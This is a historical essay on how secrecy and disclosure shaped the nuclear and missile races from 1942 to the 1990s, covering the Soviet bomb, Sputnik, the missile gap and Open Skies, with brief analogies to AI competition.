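### A German bomb that was not coming

According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, Germany decided in 1942 not to make a serious effort to build a bomb. Full-scale work on the Manhattan Project began late that year, so the Allies were racing a country that was not seriously trying to build one.

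Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, rates the German effort much higher, saying that the physicist Werner Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him. That is hard to reconcile with Holloway's account. It also conflicts with the findings of Flerov and other Soviet scientists, who went to Germany in 1945 and learned that the German project had not advanced very far.

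If Germany had truthfully said that it was not building a bomb, the Manhattan Project would probably still have continued. The two sides were at war, the Allies could not inspect German laboratories, and a Germany that was building a bomb would have issued the same denial. The work continued even after Germany's defeat in May 1945, and President Harry Truman used two bombs against Japan that August. The German scare is good evidence that fear of an unseen rival can drive an enormous programme, but it is much weaker evidence that disclosure would have removed the fear.

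Heisenberg claimed after the war that fear had also motivated the Nazi government, which became more interested in nuclear physics when it heard that the American military was funding atomic research. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* casts doubt on this, since the American government had not allocated money for a bomb before the war broke out. Alarming newspaper stories may have been enough to increase the Nazi government's interest.

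### Hiroshima

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later Stalin signed a decree that put Beria in charge of a special committee on the bomb, and the small Soviet project became a crash programme. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Stalin told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like. You won't be refused."

Stalin sped up the Soviet bomb project after Hiroshima, but he learned several things from the attack at once. It proved that the bomb worked, which answered Beria's doubts. It also showed how much the weapon could matter in international politics, and that the Americans were willing to use it. Holloway writes that Stalin saw the attack as a move against the Soviet Union, meant to deny it gains in the Far East and give the United States the upper hand in the postwar settlement. News of a successful desert test would have told Stalin much less, and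 he might have reacted less strongly.

Holloway believes Stalin would have wanted a bomb even if the Americans had kept him informed, because he feared their monopoly. If so, Hiroshima affected when he made the bomb a priority more than whether he would build one.

After the war, scientists who opposed tighter secrecy argued that the bomb had only one real secret, that it could work, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. Generals such as Groves disagreed. They thought a country starting from scratch would have to rediscover many industrial techniques, so secrecy could make a bomb more expensive and delay it, even if it could not prevent it. Wellerstein sees some merit in both arguments.

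The Soviet programme gives Groves some support. Kurchatov had proof that a bomb was possible, stolen designs and as much money as he asked for, yet he needed four years, while the Americans had taken less than three from the start of full-scale work to Hiroshima. The comparison is not quite fair, because the war had devastated the Soviet Union and its uranium ore was much poorer, but it shows how much work remained after the Soviets knew a bomb was possible.

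### The Smyth Report

On 12 August, six days after Hiroshima, the American government disclosed much more. Groves released an official account of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, as Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011) describes. The account covered the basic physics and explained which methods of producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb) had worked, and roughly how. It omitted details of the chemistry, the metallurgy and the weapon itself.

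The project's civilian scientists wanted Americans to have the facts they needed as citizens, and Groves wanted a clear limit on what people could discuss. He thought foreigners could easily learn the broad picture from newspapers, so he focused on protecting the details. Critics at the time replied that the broad picture was the valuable part, because a country that knew which routes worked would work out the details itself. McCandlish had much the same worry about publishing what drove Anthropic's speed-up.

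Soviet scientists read the report closely. The first edition, of about 1,000 copies, mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had nearly prevented the American plutonium reactors from working. Some products of fission make further fission harder, which would be useful for a country building its first reactor to know in advance. Somebody removed the sentence before Princeton University Press published a new edition in September. The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but their version included the missing sentence word for word. The American physicist Arnold Kramish, who compared the editions in 1948, concluded that the Soviets had almost certainly noticed whatever the Americans had hoped they would miss.

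The Smyth Report probably had little to do with Stalin's decision to start a crash programme. He signed the decree only eight days after the report's release, and Hiroshima had already given him reason enough. The report may have been more useful to the scientists inside the programme. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues about the espionage, so he had to present stolen ideas as his own in meetings and seminars, but he could give the report to anyone because it had been published in the United States.

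### How much time the Soviets saved

Most estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviets range from six months to three years. In November 1950, Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, put Fuchs's contribution at one to two years, according to a contemporary news report, Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) estimated that all the spies together saved about two years. Holloway's book suggests the largest saving, concluding that the Soviets, who built a bomb in 1949, could have done so by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence.

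These numbers are less certain than their rough agreement suggests. Wellerstein thinks the saving is hard to quantify because the Soviets did not entirely trust the stolen information and repeated all of the work themselves. He adds that most of the work of making a bomb is producing fissile material, a problem the Soviets had to solve mostly on their own.

The Soviet shortage of plutonium supports his point. Holloway reports that after testing their first bomb in August 1949, the Soviets did not have enough plutonium for a second until 1 November or for a third until 28 December. This suggests they were waiting for plutonium rather than a design. If so, Fuchs's sketch of the bomb may have saved them less time than the estimates imply, although other intelligence covered the production of fissile material.

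The United States and Britain also bought up foreign supplies of high-grade uranium ore, which is at least 50 per cent uranium. The Soviets often had to use ore with as little as 1 or 2 per cent uranium. Steury agrees that the low-grade ore held them back, and more information could not have improved its quality.

The time Hiroshima saved the Soviet project is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how long Beria would otherwise have doubted his spies. It might have been about a year, or much more if he would have held out until the Americans threatened Moscow with the bomb.

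### The test that Moscow concealed

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. Soviet leaders wanted to avoid giving the United States a reason to accelerate its own nuclear work, according to the National Security Archive.

The Soviets did not know that the Americans could detect a test from the air. On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive particles on its filters. The detection system had already raised 111 alerts, all with natural causes such as earthquakes, so American and British scientists spent nearly three weeks checking this one. On 23 September Truman announced that "within recent weeks an atomic explosion occurred in the U.S.S.R." According to History News Network, he wanted to pre-empt any triumphant announcement from the Kremlin.

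American intelligence had expected the test much later. The table shows the estimates of the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates, which Steury collected.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but probably not before 1953 |
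| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test, the same office issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

The analysts relied on prewar geological surveys that showed little usable uranium in the Soviet Union, even after they received contrary evidence in early 1947. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity can separate uranium metal from ore, and the shipments implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of the metal a month.

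American analysts also used the timetable of their own country's project to estimate when the Soviets would have a bomb. Steury criticises them for making no allowance for what the Soviets had gained from espionage, from information made public after the war, and from knowing that a bomb could work. The United States thus underestimated how much its own disclosures could help the Soviets.

### The hydrogen bomb

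The Soviet test revived American interest in the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off a much more powerful explosion. Los Alamos had worked on the idea since the war without finding a workable design. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed developing it. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, supporters won by pointing out that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb much earlier than expected and might well be ahead on the hydrogen bomb too. Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would go ahead.

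Supporters of the hydrogen bomb were planning for the worst case, because the United States knew nothing about Soviet work on the weapon and would learn nothing until the first Soviet test of one in August 1953. The Russian weapons scientist German Goncharov, who later studied the Soviet records, concluded that in 1950 the two countries had about equally good ideas. A truthful Soviet disclosure would therefore have ended Washington's fear that it was behind, but confirmed that the race was close. Truman probably would not have cancelled the project on that basis.

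His announcement increased the urgency of the Soviet effort, as did the first full American test in November 1952 and another in 1954. Goncharov found that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest about the weapon's design from the 1952 test. They worked out the crucial idea themselves in early 1954. This is fairly good evidence that a sign that a weapon is feasible can spur a rival without revealing how to build it, although the Soviets were already working on a hydrogen bomb and nobody knows how much the announcement and tests sped up their work.

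The stolen methods helped less with the hydrogen bomb than with the first atomic bomb. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, but they did not work. The physicist Hans Bethe argued in 1952 that a Soviet programme that followed them must have failed in the same way. Goncharov's research largely supports his argument, since Soviet scientists struggled until early 1954 to build a practicable bomb from their version of the early American design.

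Four days before Truman's announcement, Fuchs confessed to spying. Holloway thinks the confession came too late to affect the decision. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves that question open but says the case certainly influenced a second directive from Truman. Finding out what a rival had learned apparently gave the leader another reason to hurry.

### Separating the bomb from the news of it

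Truman also asked for a study of what the Soviet test meant. The resulting policy paper, NSC-68, went to the National Security Council in April 1950. It warned that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a surprise nuclear attack within four or five years, and called for a rapid military build-up.

The Soviet test was only one of the causes. Paul Nitze, the paper's main author, thought war was considerably more likely than it had been the previous autumn, when the Soviets tested their bomb and the communists won in China, according to the chapter "NSC-68" in *America's Cold Warrior*. The paper's recommendations seemed unrealistic until North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. The defence budget then tripled between 1950 and 1953, but the war caused much of the increase.

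The Soviets had only a handful of deliverable atomic weapons by the end of 1951, and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. Yet in October 1949 the US Air Force estimated that they could already deliver atomic bombs to targets in the north-western United States. Washington knew that the Soviets had a bomb but not how many they had, and overestimated their arsenal. Moscow encouraged the mistake by trying to give the impression that it had possessed the bomb since 1947.

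In early 1950, the United States was responding mostly to the news of the Soviet bomb and to what it expected the Soviets to build next. Holloway thinks the test might have remained a secret if the detection system had not been ready, and the system had begun operating routinely only in the spring of 1949. If it had started six months later, Washington might have gone on expecting a Soviet bomb in 1953. Fuchs's confession would still have caused alarm, but the hydrogen bomb's supporters would not have had their best argument.

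Having the bomb may also have changed Soviet behaviour directly. The National Security Archive says it emboldened Stalin to support the invasion of South Korea. Holloway is more doubtful. Nearly four weeks after the test, the Soviet leadership told North Korea not to attack, and Stalin changed his mind only the following January. Holloway thinks the communist victory in China influenced Stalin more than the bomb did, because Stalin knew how few bombs he had.

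### Why the United States did not attack first

Gentile writes that the idea of a preventive war against the Soviet Union became widespread among American planners after 1945, but that leaders often spoke of it cryptically because Americans disliked the thought of striking first. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly called for a war to secure peace, and the government disowned his remarks.

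One obstacle was that an attack might not have worked. The American stockpile held 9 atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, reported that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. In Fearon's model, waiting looked better than fighting because the expected gain from a war was so small.

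The CIA's estimates also made waiting look safe, because a government that expects its rival's first bomb in 1953 has no need to attack in 1949. In Bas and Coe's model, the observer attacks when the weapon seems imminent, and the Soviet bomb never seemed imminent to Washington. Soviet secrecy may therefore have prevented an attack, but only if the Americans would have ordered one with better information. The committee's report suggests that they would have hesitated.

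Secrecy about how many bombs they had may have protected the Soviets after the test as well. If Moscow had proved in October 1949 that it did not yet have enough plutonium for a second bomb, it could have calmed the planners who feared an attack on American cities. But it would also have shown anyone who favoured preventive war that this was the best time to attack.

Carnegie Quarterly credits Fuchs with revealing to Moscow how few bombs the Americans had after the war, far too few to seriously threaten the Soviet Union. Stalin did not slow his own programme. The information may have reassured him about the immediate danger, but he still wanted to end the American monopoly.

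### Niels Bohr's proposal

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr and Vannevar Bush, head of the American wartime research office, believed the best way to avoid an arms race was to disclose how the bomb had been developed but not how to manufacture it. Bohr wanted to approach the Soviet Union before anyone used the bomb, as a first step towards international control. President Franklin Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, rejected the idea in September 1944 and wanted to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

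Bohr's case looks stronger now that historians know about Fuchs's spying. Telling Moscow that the project existed would have given away very little, and might have made the Americans seem less threatening than they did when they hid the bomb from an ally and then used it. Groves made the main argument for refusing, which was that secrecy gained the United States time. Truman later believed that the bomb would also give him diplomatic leverage with Stalin, although this was not his main reason for using it.

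But an official approach could also have accelerated the Soviets. Beria suspected that his spies' reports were a trick, and a statement from Roosevelt might have convinced him they were true a year before Hiroshima did. Or he might have dismissed the statement as a more elaborate trick. Holloway thinks Stalin would probably not have agreed to international control even if the Americans had kept him informed, since he would still have wanted his own bomb.

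The United States, the Soviet Union and several other countries began talks on international control in 1946 but failed to agree. By then the Americans had used the bomb and Stalin had started a crash programme, so the failure is weak evidence of what Bohr might have achieved in 1944.

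## Sputnik and the missile gap, 1957 to 1962

The Soviet Union, which had hidden its first atomic test, launched its first satellite, Sputnik, on 4 October 1957 and announced the news about two hours after it reached orbit. Radio operators in other countries could pick up the satellite's beep, so nobody had to rely on Moscow's claim.

### What Sputnik proved

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS reported the successful flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and claimed that Soviet missiles could now reach any part of the world. The CIA could neither confirm nor deny this, according to *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017). Sputnik made the claim much easier to believe. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can probably also carry a warhead to another continent, and the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told the National Security Council on 10 October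 that the Soviets had combined their missile and satellite programmes.

Sputnik's launch did not show how many missiles the Soviets had, how accurate they were or how quickly a crew could fire one. Unlike a warhead, a satellite does not have to survive reentry and hit a target. The launch would have looked the same whether the Soviets had built a handful of rockets or five hundred, so a cautious planner could assume the larger number.

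Sputnik surprised officials much less than it surprised the public. In 1955, shortly after the White House announced plans for an American satellite, the Soviets announced that they would launch satellites too. In the summer of 1957, a Soviet scientist told the press to expect a launch "in the next few months". American intelligence had estimated in December 1955 that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could do it that year.

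Ryan and Keeley, a CIA analyst and a CIA historian, conclude that there was no intelligence failure. They have an interest in defending the agency, but the record of the October meeting mostly supports them. Dulles said the launch had not come as a surprise. But Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, admitted at the same meeting that Soviet rocketry was more advanced than American officials had believed. In its own 1958 review, the CIA also conceded that it had predicted what the Soviets could do but not that they would do it.

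In April 1956, however, Leonid Sedov, whom the CIA regarded as the Soviet satellite programme's lead scientist, said that the satellites might not be ready in time. CIA analysts could not tell whether he was admitting to difficulties or trying to persuade the Americans not to hurry. They had no means of checking, so his statement did little to reassure them.

### A public that knew less than its government

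President Dwight D. Eisenhower did not want a race. On 10 October he told his officials to say that the United States had a good plan for a satellite and would stick to it. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, feared that American scientists would end up trying to do everything before the Russians did.

Within a year, however, the government had created two new agencies and greatly increased its support for science. The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in February 1958 to run ambitious military research, and NASA, the civilian space agency, opened that October. In September, Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which authorised about $1 billion over four years, much of it for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. The budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for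 basic research, rose from about $40 million in 1958 to $134 million in 1959.

Much of the technical work had begun before Sputnik. The American satellite programme, Vanguard, began in 1955, and by October 1957 its team had completed one satellite and was building three more. The Army had proposed using an existing rocket that could have been ready a year before Vanguard. Eisenhower's administration chose Vanguard partly for its better instruments and partly to keep the satellite separate from military missiles. The United States launched its first satellite on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik, which was possible only because the Army already had a suitable rocket.

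The large American missile programmes also began before Sputnik. Eisenhower told the council that the country had made no all-out effort on ballistic missiles until a committee under James Killian reported in 1955. Missile spending would therefore have risen in the late 1950s even without Sputnik, as the new missiles moved from design to production, so not all of the increase after 1957 was a reaction to the satellite.

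Sputnik mainly changed the politics. The acceleration argument depends on a rival learning something new, and Eisenhower learned fairly little from the launch, but most members of Congress and most voters learned a great deal, and Congress controlled the money. A disclosure can therefore speed up a government that already knew its contents, if it alarms the people that government answers to. This could easily happen with AI, where commentators already call a rival's surprising release a "Sputnik moment".

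The two countries' announcement policies made the alarm worse. The Soviets had said they would not announce a launch until the satellite was in orbit, while the Americans announced their attempts in advance. When an American attempt ran into trouble that December, a participant at the National Security Council complained that it had made the country "the laughing-stock of the whole Free World". George Allen, director of the US Information Agency, wanted to announce nothing next time until the satellite was in orbit. Since the public saw American failures but only Soviet successes, it probably thought the Soviets were further ahead than they were.

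Eisenhower could have offered some reassurance. Photographs from the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, had shown that the Soviets were not far ahead in ICBMs. In November 1957, Dulles advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but he refused. Soviet radar had tracked the flights since 1956, so the secret was kept mainly from Americans. But an open admission would have embarrassed Soviet leaders and might have forced them to respond, so Eisenhower accepted the criticism at home.

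### Counting missiles that nobody had seen

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, exploited the uncertainty. After Sputnik he said that military aircraft belonged in museums, and American analysts later wrote in an estimate that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". In December 1957 the Washington Post reported that a secret government study, the Gaither Report, described the United States as being in grave peril. *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise* connects that leak with the later charge of a "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union had or would soon have many more ICBMs than the United States. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

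American intelligence agencies produced their main forecast in February 1960, and the State Department's Office of the Historian has published it as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. The analysts had almost no missile sightings to count, so they asked how many missiles Soviet planners would want. They calculated that 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961 would very probably do severe damage to American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. But a force that large would need a crash programme, and they saw no sign of one, so they forecast 140 to 200, which they thought an orderly programme would provide.

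This method made the forecast depend heavily on what each agency believed about Soviet ambitions. The Air Force, which thought the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority", forecast 640 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1963, while the main estimate was 350 to 450. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) summarises another set of forecasts from 1960, in which the Army and Navy expected 50 by mid-1961, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. The Air Force also had the most to gain from a high number, because it would operate the American ICBMs built in response. This does not prove bad faith, but the agencies had little direct evidence that could correct a convenient assumption.

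In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The table compares the February 1960 forecast with the new estimate, which the Office of the Historian reprints as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Date | Main forecast, February 1960 | Air Force, February 1960 | Main estimate, September 1961 | Air Force, September 1961 |
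|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 | About 50 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | No figure | About 100 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | About 250 |

Even 10 was too high. The Soviets had deployed only four R-7s, their first ICBM, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. The forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times the real figure.

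The R-7, the rocket that launched Sputnik, was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, so the Soviets built very few and worked on a smaller successor. The Air Force still argued in September 1961 that the missile's early availability and excellent test record meant the Soviets must have deployed many of them. It had inferred the number of missiles from their performance, and was badly wrong. Someone could make a similar mistake by inferring from an impressive AI model that its developer can run it cheaply for millions of users.

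### What the photographs changed

U-2 aircraft flew over the Soviet Union from 1956 until the Soviets shot one down on 1 May 1960. That August, Corona, an American satellite programme, first returned film from orbit. Gresham, writing for the Warfare History Network, thinks the U-2 improved the estimates somewhat, but that they became credible only with Corona and other new sources.

Analysts could recognise an ICBM site because it closely resembled the launch areas at Soviet test ranges. By September 1961 they believed they had good coverage of more than half the territory where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. Many suspected areas turned out to have no missile complex. Two of the five confirmed or possible complexes they found were in places nobody had suspected.

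The photographs covered only half the territory, so the analysts set the top of their range at 25 to allow for a few operational sites that they might have missed. They were also fairly confident about the near future, because a much larger force would require a major construction programme, which they expected to detect. The reassurance therefore depended both on the cameras and on missile sites being large, fixed and slow to build.

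The forecast for 1963 supports their confidence. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), an estimate since published by the Office of the Historian, put the Soviet force at 105 to 120 operational launchers in October of that year. That is within the range of 75 to 125 that the analysts had forecast in 1961 for mid-1963. The February 1960 forecast, by contrast, was about three or four times too high.

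Sputnik and the missile gap come closer than any other case in this history to a clean test. After an impressive display that nobody could verify, Americans could imagine a huge Soviet arsenal, and their estimate of it fell by about nine-tenths once they had reconnaissance photographs. The photographs were probably not the only cause, since the estimate also drew on activity at the test ranges and on clandestine sources, and censors have removed many of the passages that describe the evidence.

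The case is much weaker evidence that a leader can reassure rivals by voluntarily disclosing its capabilities. The Americans believed the photographs because they had taken them without Soviet help. Moscow had rejected Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies offer to let each side photograph the other from the air. Analysts who distrusted Sedov's modest remark about satellites would hardly have believed Khrushchev if he had announced in 1960 that he had four ICBMs at Plesetsk.

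The photographs also confirmed that the Soviets had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe. A West German minister who read the September estimate would have had little reason to feel reassured.

The lower estimate did not stop the American build-up either. Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy secretary of defence, told the broadcaster WGBH that by February or March 1961 the new administration had concluded that the gap was in America's favour. It still sped up deliveries of Polaris missile submarines and expanded production of a new ICBM, the Minuteman. The Air Force first wanted several thousand Minutemen and later asked for 2,000. Gilpatric and his superior, Robert McNamara, recommended 1,000, as Gilpatric recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric,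 1986*.

A thousand was still roughly ten times the force that the analysts expected the Soviets to have in mid-1963. The better intelligence may have helped McNamara resist an even larger number, but it did not lead the United States to stop building once it knew it was ahead. In terms of the reassurance argument, Washington believed the evidence and lowered its estimate of the threat, but it did not respond by building less than it had already planned.

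### Telling Moscow what Washington knew

The Americans chose to make their discovery public. Gilpatric disclosed it on 21 October 1961 in a speech to businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia. Kennedy had read the speech beforehand, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk had made changes. The United States and the Soviet Union were then in a dangerous dispute over Western access to Berlin.

Gilpatric said that the United States had 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons. He claimed that even after a Soviet surprise attack, it could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in attacking first. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long excerpts from the speech. Gilpatric did not say how many missiles the Soviets had or how the Americans knew, but Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman Anyone Who Attacks U.S. Will Be Destroyed* quotes him as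 saying that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to accept "the Kremlin boasts".

Gilpatric later said that the speech was meant to convince Moscow that the administration was ready for a confrontation over Berlin, and to persuade NATO allies to accept a strategy that relied more on conventional forces. He said his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers went more easily afterwards because he could discuss the figures in public.

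The news was much worse for Khrushchev. He already knew that he had very few ICBMs, but Washington's overestimate had given him some protection. Now he had to assume that the Americans knew how weak he was, and perhaps where his missiles were. The Soviet sites were not hardened against a nuclear blast, so an attacker who knew where they were might be able to destroy the missiles before launch. The photographs had reassured the Americans who studied them, but telling Moscow what they showed gave the Soviets a new reason to be afraid.

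Before the speech, according to a passage on Weapons and Warfare, American officials weighed the benefit of deflating Khrushchev, who was using nuclear threats to put pressure on Berlin, against the risk that the news would seem threatening. An observer can get all the reassurance it needs without telling the other side anything. The Americans spoke because they also wanted to deter the Soviets and persuade their own allies, which required making the information public.

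### The missiles in Cuba

About seven months after the speech, Soviet leaders decided to send nuclear missiles to Cuba. One explanation is that Gilpatric had exposed Khrushchev's bluff, and Khrushchev needed a quick way to make the threat real. He had few new ICBMs ready, but he had plenty of shorter-range missiles that could reach American cities from Cuba. The Soviets planned to install 24 launchers for missiles with a range of just over 1,000 miles and 16 for missiles with a range of 2,500 miles, according to Weapons and Warfare. Those 40 launchers would have outnumbered all the Soviet ICBM launchers in American analysts' estimate from the previous September.

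Some historians doubt that the speech mattered much. Khrushchev maintained that he had sent the missiles to protect Cuba, which is plausible because the United States had sponsored a failed invasion there in April 1961. That explanation also helped him justify removing them. The Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* notes that the United States seemed to promise not to invade Cuba in return for their removal. Khrushchev could therefore claim that the missiles had served their purpose.

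Khrushchev also resented the American missiles in Turkey, which were about as close to the Soviet Union as Cuba is to the United States. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* argues that the myth of the missile gap helped lead the United States to deploy missiles in Europe. If that is right, Khrushchev's boasts helped create one of the threats he was responding to when he put missiles in Cuba. The crisis could have resulted partly from the original exaggeration and partly from Gilpatric's speech correcting it.

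Moscow may also have learned less from the speech than it appears. McNamara had told reporters early in 1961 that there was no gap in the Soviets' favour, although the White House was embarrassed and the story soon faded. Soviet leaders had known for years that American planes were photographing their territory. Most importantly, the Soviets were far behind whether or not anyone said so. The Arms Control Association puts the American stockpile in October 1962 at about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet one at about 3,000. A leader facing that imbalance might have wanted missiles in Cuba even if Gilpatric had not given the speech.

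The speech may have been a contributing cause, but it was probably not the main one. The strongest evidence that it mattered would be a Soviet record from early 1962 in which Khrushchev or his advisers cited American knowledge of their weakness as a reason to act. A general complaint about American superiority would not be enough, because Khrushchev could have made one without the speech.

Khrushchev planned to finish deploying the missiles in Cuba in secret in October 1962 and tell Kennedy after the American congressional elections in November. In Bas and Coe's model, the safest course for a state nearing a new capability is to hide it until the weapon is ready and then reveal it immediately. Khrushchev's plan was close to this. But a U-2 photographed the sites on 14 October, before the work was complete, and Kennedy's advisers spent the next few days debating whether to bomb them.

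## Open Skies and other military confidence-building measures

On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory without limit. The proposal came before American U-2s photographed the Soviet Union without permission. According to *Open Skies: The 1955 Proposal and its Current Revival*, Eisenhower wanted to test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament and to learn what it was keeping secret about its military.

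A confidence-building measure is an agreed exchange of information or access that lets rivals see that nobody is preparing an attack. Many scholars expect such measures to work. A policy paper from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC 2011) quotes the political scientist Stephen Van Evera's view that anything that makes the world more transparent will reduce the risk of war.

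### Why Moscow refused

Eisenhower explained his idea to Khrushchev at the buffet that evening. The American record, *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (Office of the Historian, 1955), describes the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the flights would do nothing for disarmament or security, and would only let the two intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had.

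The objection was reasonable, because confirmation is useful to anyone choosing targets and Washington had more left to learn than Moscow. Suppose Moscow already knew the locations of 80 per cent of American military sites from maps, newspapers and published budgets, while Washington knew only 20 per cent of the Soviet ones. If the flights revealed everything, Washington would learn the locations of the remaining 80 per cent of Soviet sites, while Moscow would learn only the remaining 20 per cent of American ones.

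Those percentages are invented, but some American officials expected an unequal result. Lindley reports in *Promoting Peace with Information* (2006 manuscript, published 2007) that Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expected the United States, as the more open country, to gain more intelligence than it gave up. The Soviets publicly complained that the proposal did not go far enough, but Lindley writes that they actually rejected it as a "Western espionage plot". A more even offer might also have failed, because Moscow was then rejecting international inspections in any form, according to the Office of the Historian.

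Khrushchev's son recalled in American Heritage that the refusal made the other governments at Geneva intensely suspicious, because they reasoned that the Soviet Union must be hiding something very dangerous. Much of what it hid over the next six years turned out to be weakness.

Eisenhower, meanwhile, won some of the highest approval ratings of his presidency, according to the Arms Control Association's *Open Skies Treaty*. An offer of openness can therefore benefit the side that makes it even if the rival refuses, which gives the rival a reason to distrust the next offer. The political scientist James Marquardt argues that the United States routinely uses calls for military transparency to discipline its rivals, and that this adds to the tension.

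### Announcing exercises, then inspecting them

The measures Moscow did accept were much smaller at first. Preparations for an invasion can look like a military exercise, and the Soviet Union and its allies had held exercises around Czechoslovakia before invading it in 1968. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to give at least 21 days' notice of exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. They did not have to invite observers, so rivals mostly had to trust the announcements.

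The Stockholm agreement of 1986 lowered the notification threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and doubled the notice period to 42 days. It also let states that suspected a violation send inspectors, and the host had to accept up to three inspections a year. The Vienna Document, which the same group of states adopted in 1990 and later revised, added an annual exchange of information about units, weapons and budgets, with visits to check it.

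A fixed threshold gives states a reason to declare a number just below it. Under later versions of the Vienna Document, a state had to invite observers once an exercise reached 13,000 troops. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their joint Zapad exercise in 2017, but several Western governments believed the real number was far higher.

Hungary and Romania tried inspecting each other from the air. In March 1990 almost 20,000 ethnic Hungarians and Romanians clashed in Tirgu Mures, a town in Transylvania, a region that had changed hands between the two countries several times. Romania proposed mutual flights that July. Talks began the following February, and Lindley reports that the negotiators settled the main points in three days. Each country could make four eight-hour flights a year, with seven days' notice.

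The Hungarian negotiator, Marton Krasznai, called the effects "enormous". Francis Stenger, who helped to run the later multilateral treaty for the US Defense Department, agreed that the flights had a calming effect. Both men had a professional interest in the method. Lindley suspects that the two countries got the appearance of transparency as much as actual transparency, but he thinks the appearance mattered because it helped convince the public and foreign observers that relations were stable. Whereas Sputnik had frightened a public that knew less than its government, these flights calmed the public, probably without giving either general staff much information.

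### How the Open Skies Treaty worked

President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's Open Skies idea in May 1989, partly to test Soviet openness. By then both superpowers had spy satellites, so they argued mainly about how much more the surveillance aircraft should be able to detect. NATO wanted sharp sensors because it kept its forces at low readiness and needed early warning of an attack. Moscow thought sensors good enough to show large troop movements were sufficient. It proposed a common fleet with one centre to process the images, which would have removed the American lead in sensors.

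Twenty-five states signed the Open Skies Treaty in March 1992, and it came into force in January 2002. Its main rules were designed to reveal large military movements without exposing everything else.

| Rule | What it required |
|---|---|
| Quotas | Each state had to accept a set number of flights a year: 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 4 for Spain |
| Notice | 72 hours before the observers arrived, and 24 hours for the route |
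| Access | The host could propose changes for safety or weather but could not close any territory |
| Duration | The observers had to finish within 96 hours of arriving |
| Cameras | Ground resolution no finer than 30 centimetres |
| Infrared and radar | No finer than 50 centimetres and 3 metres |
| Images | Any member could request copies from any flight |

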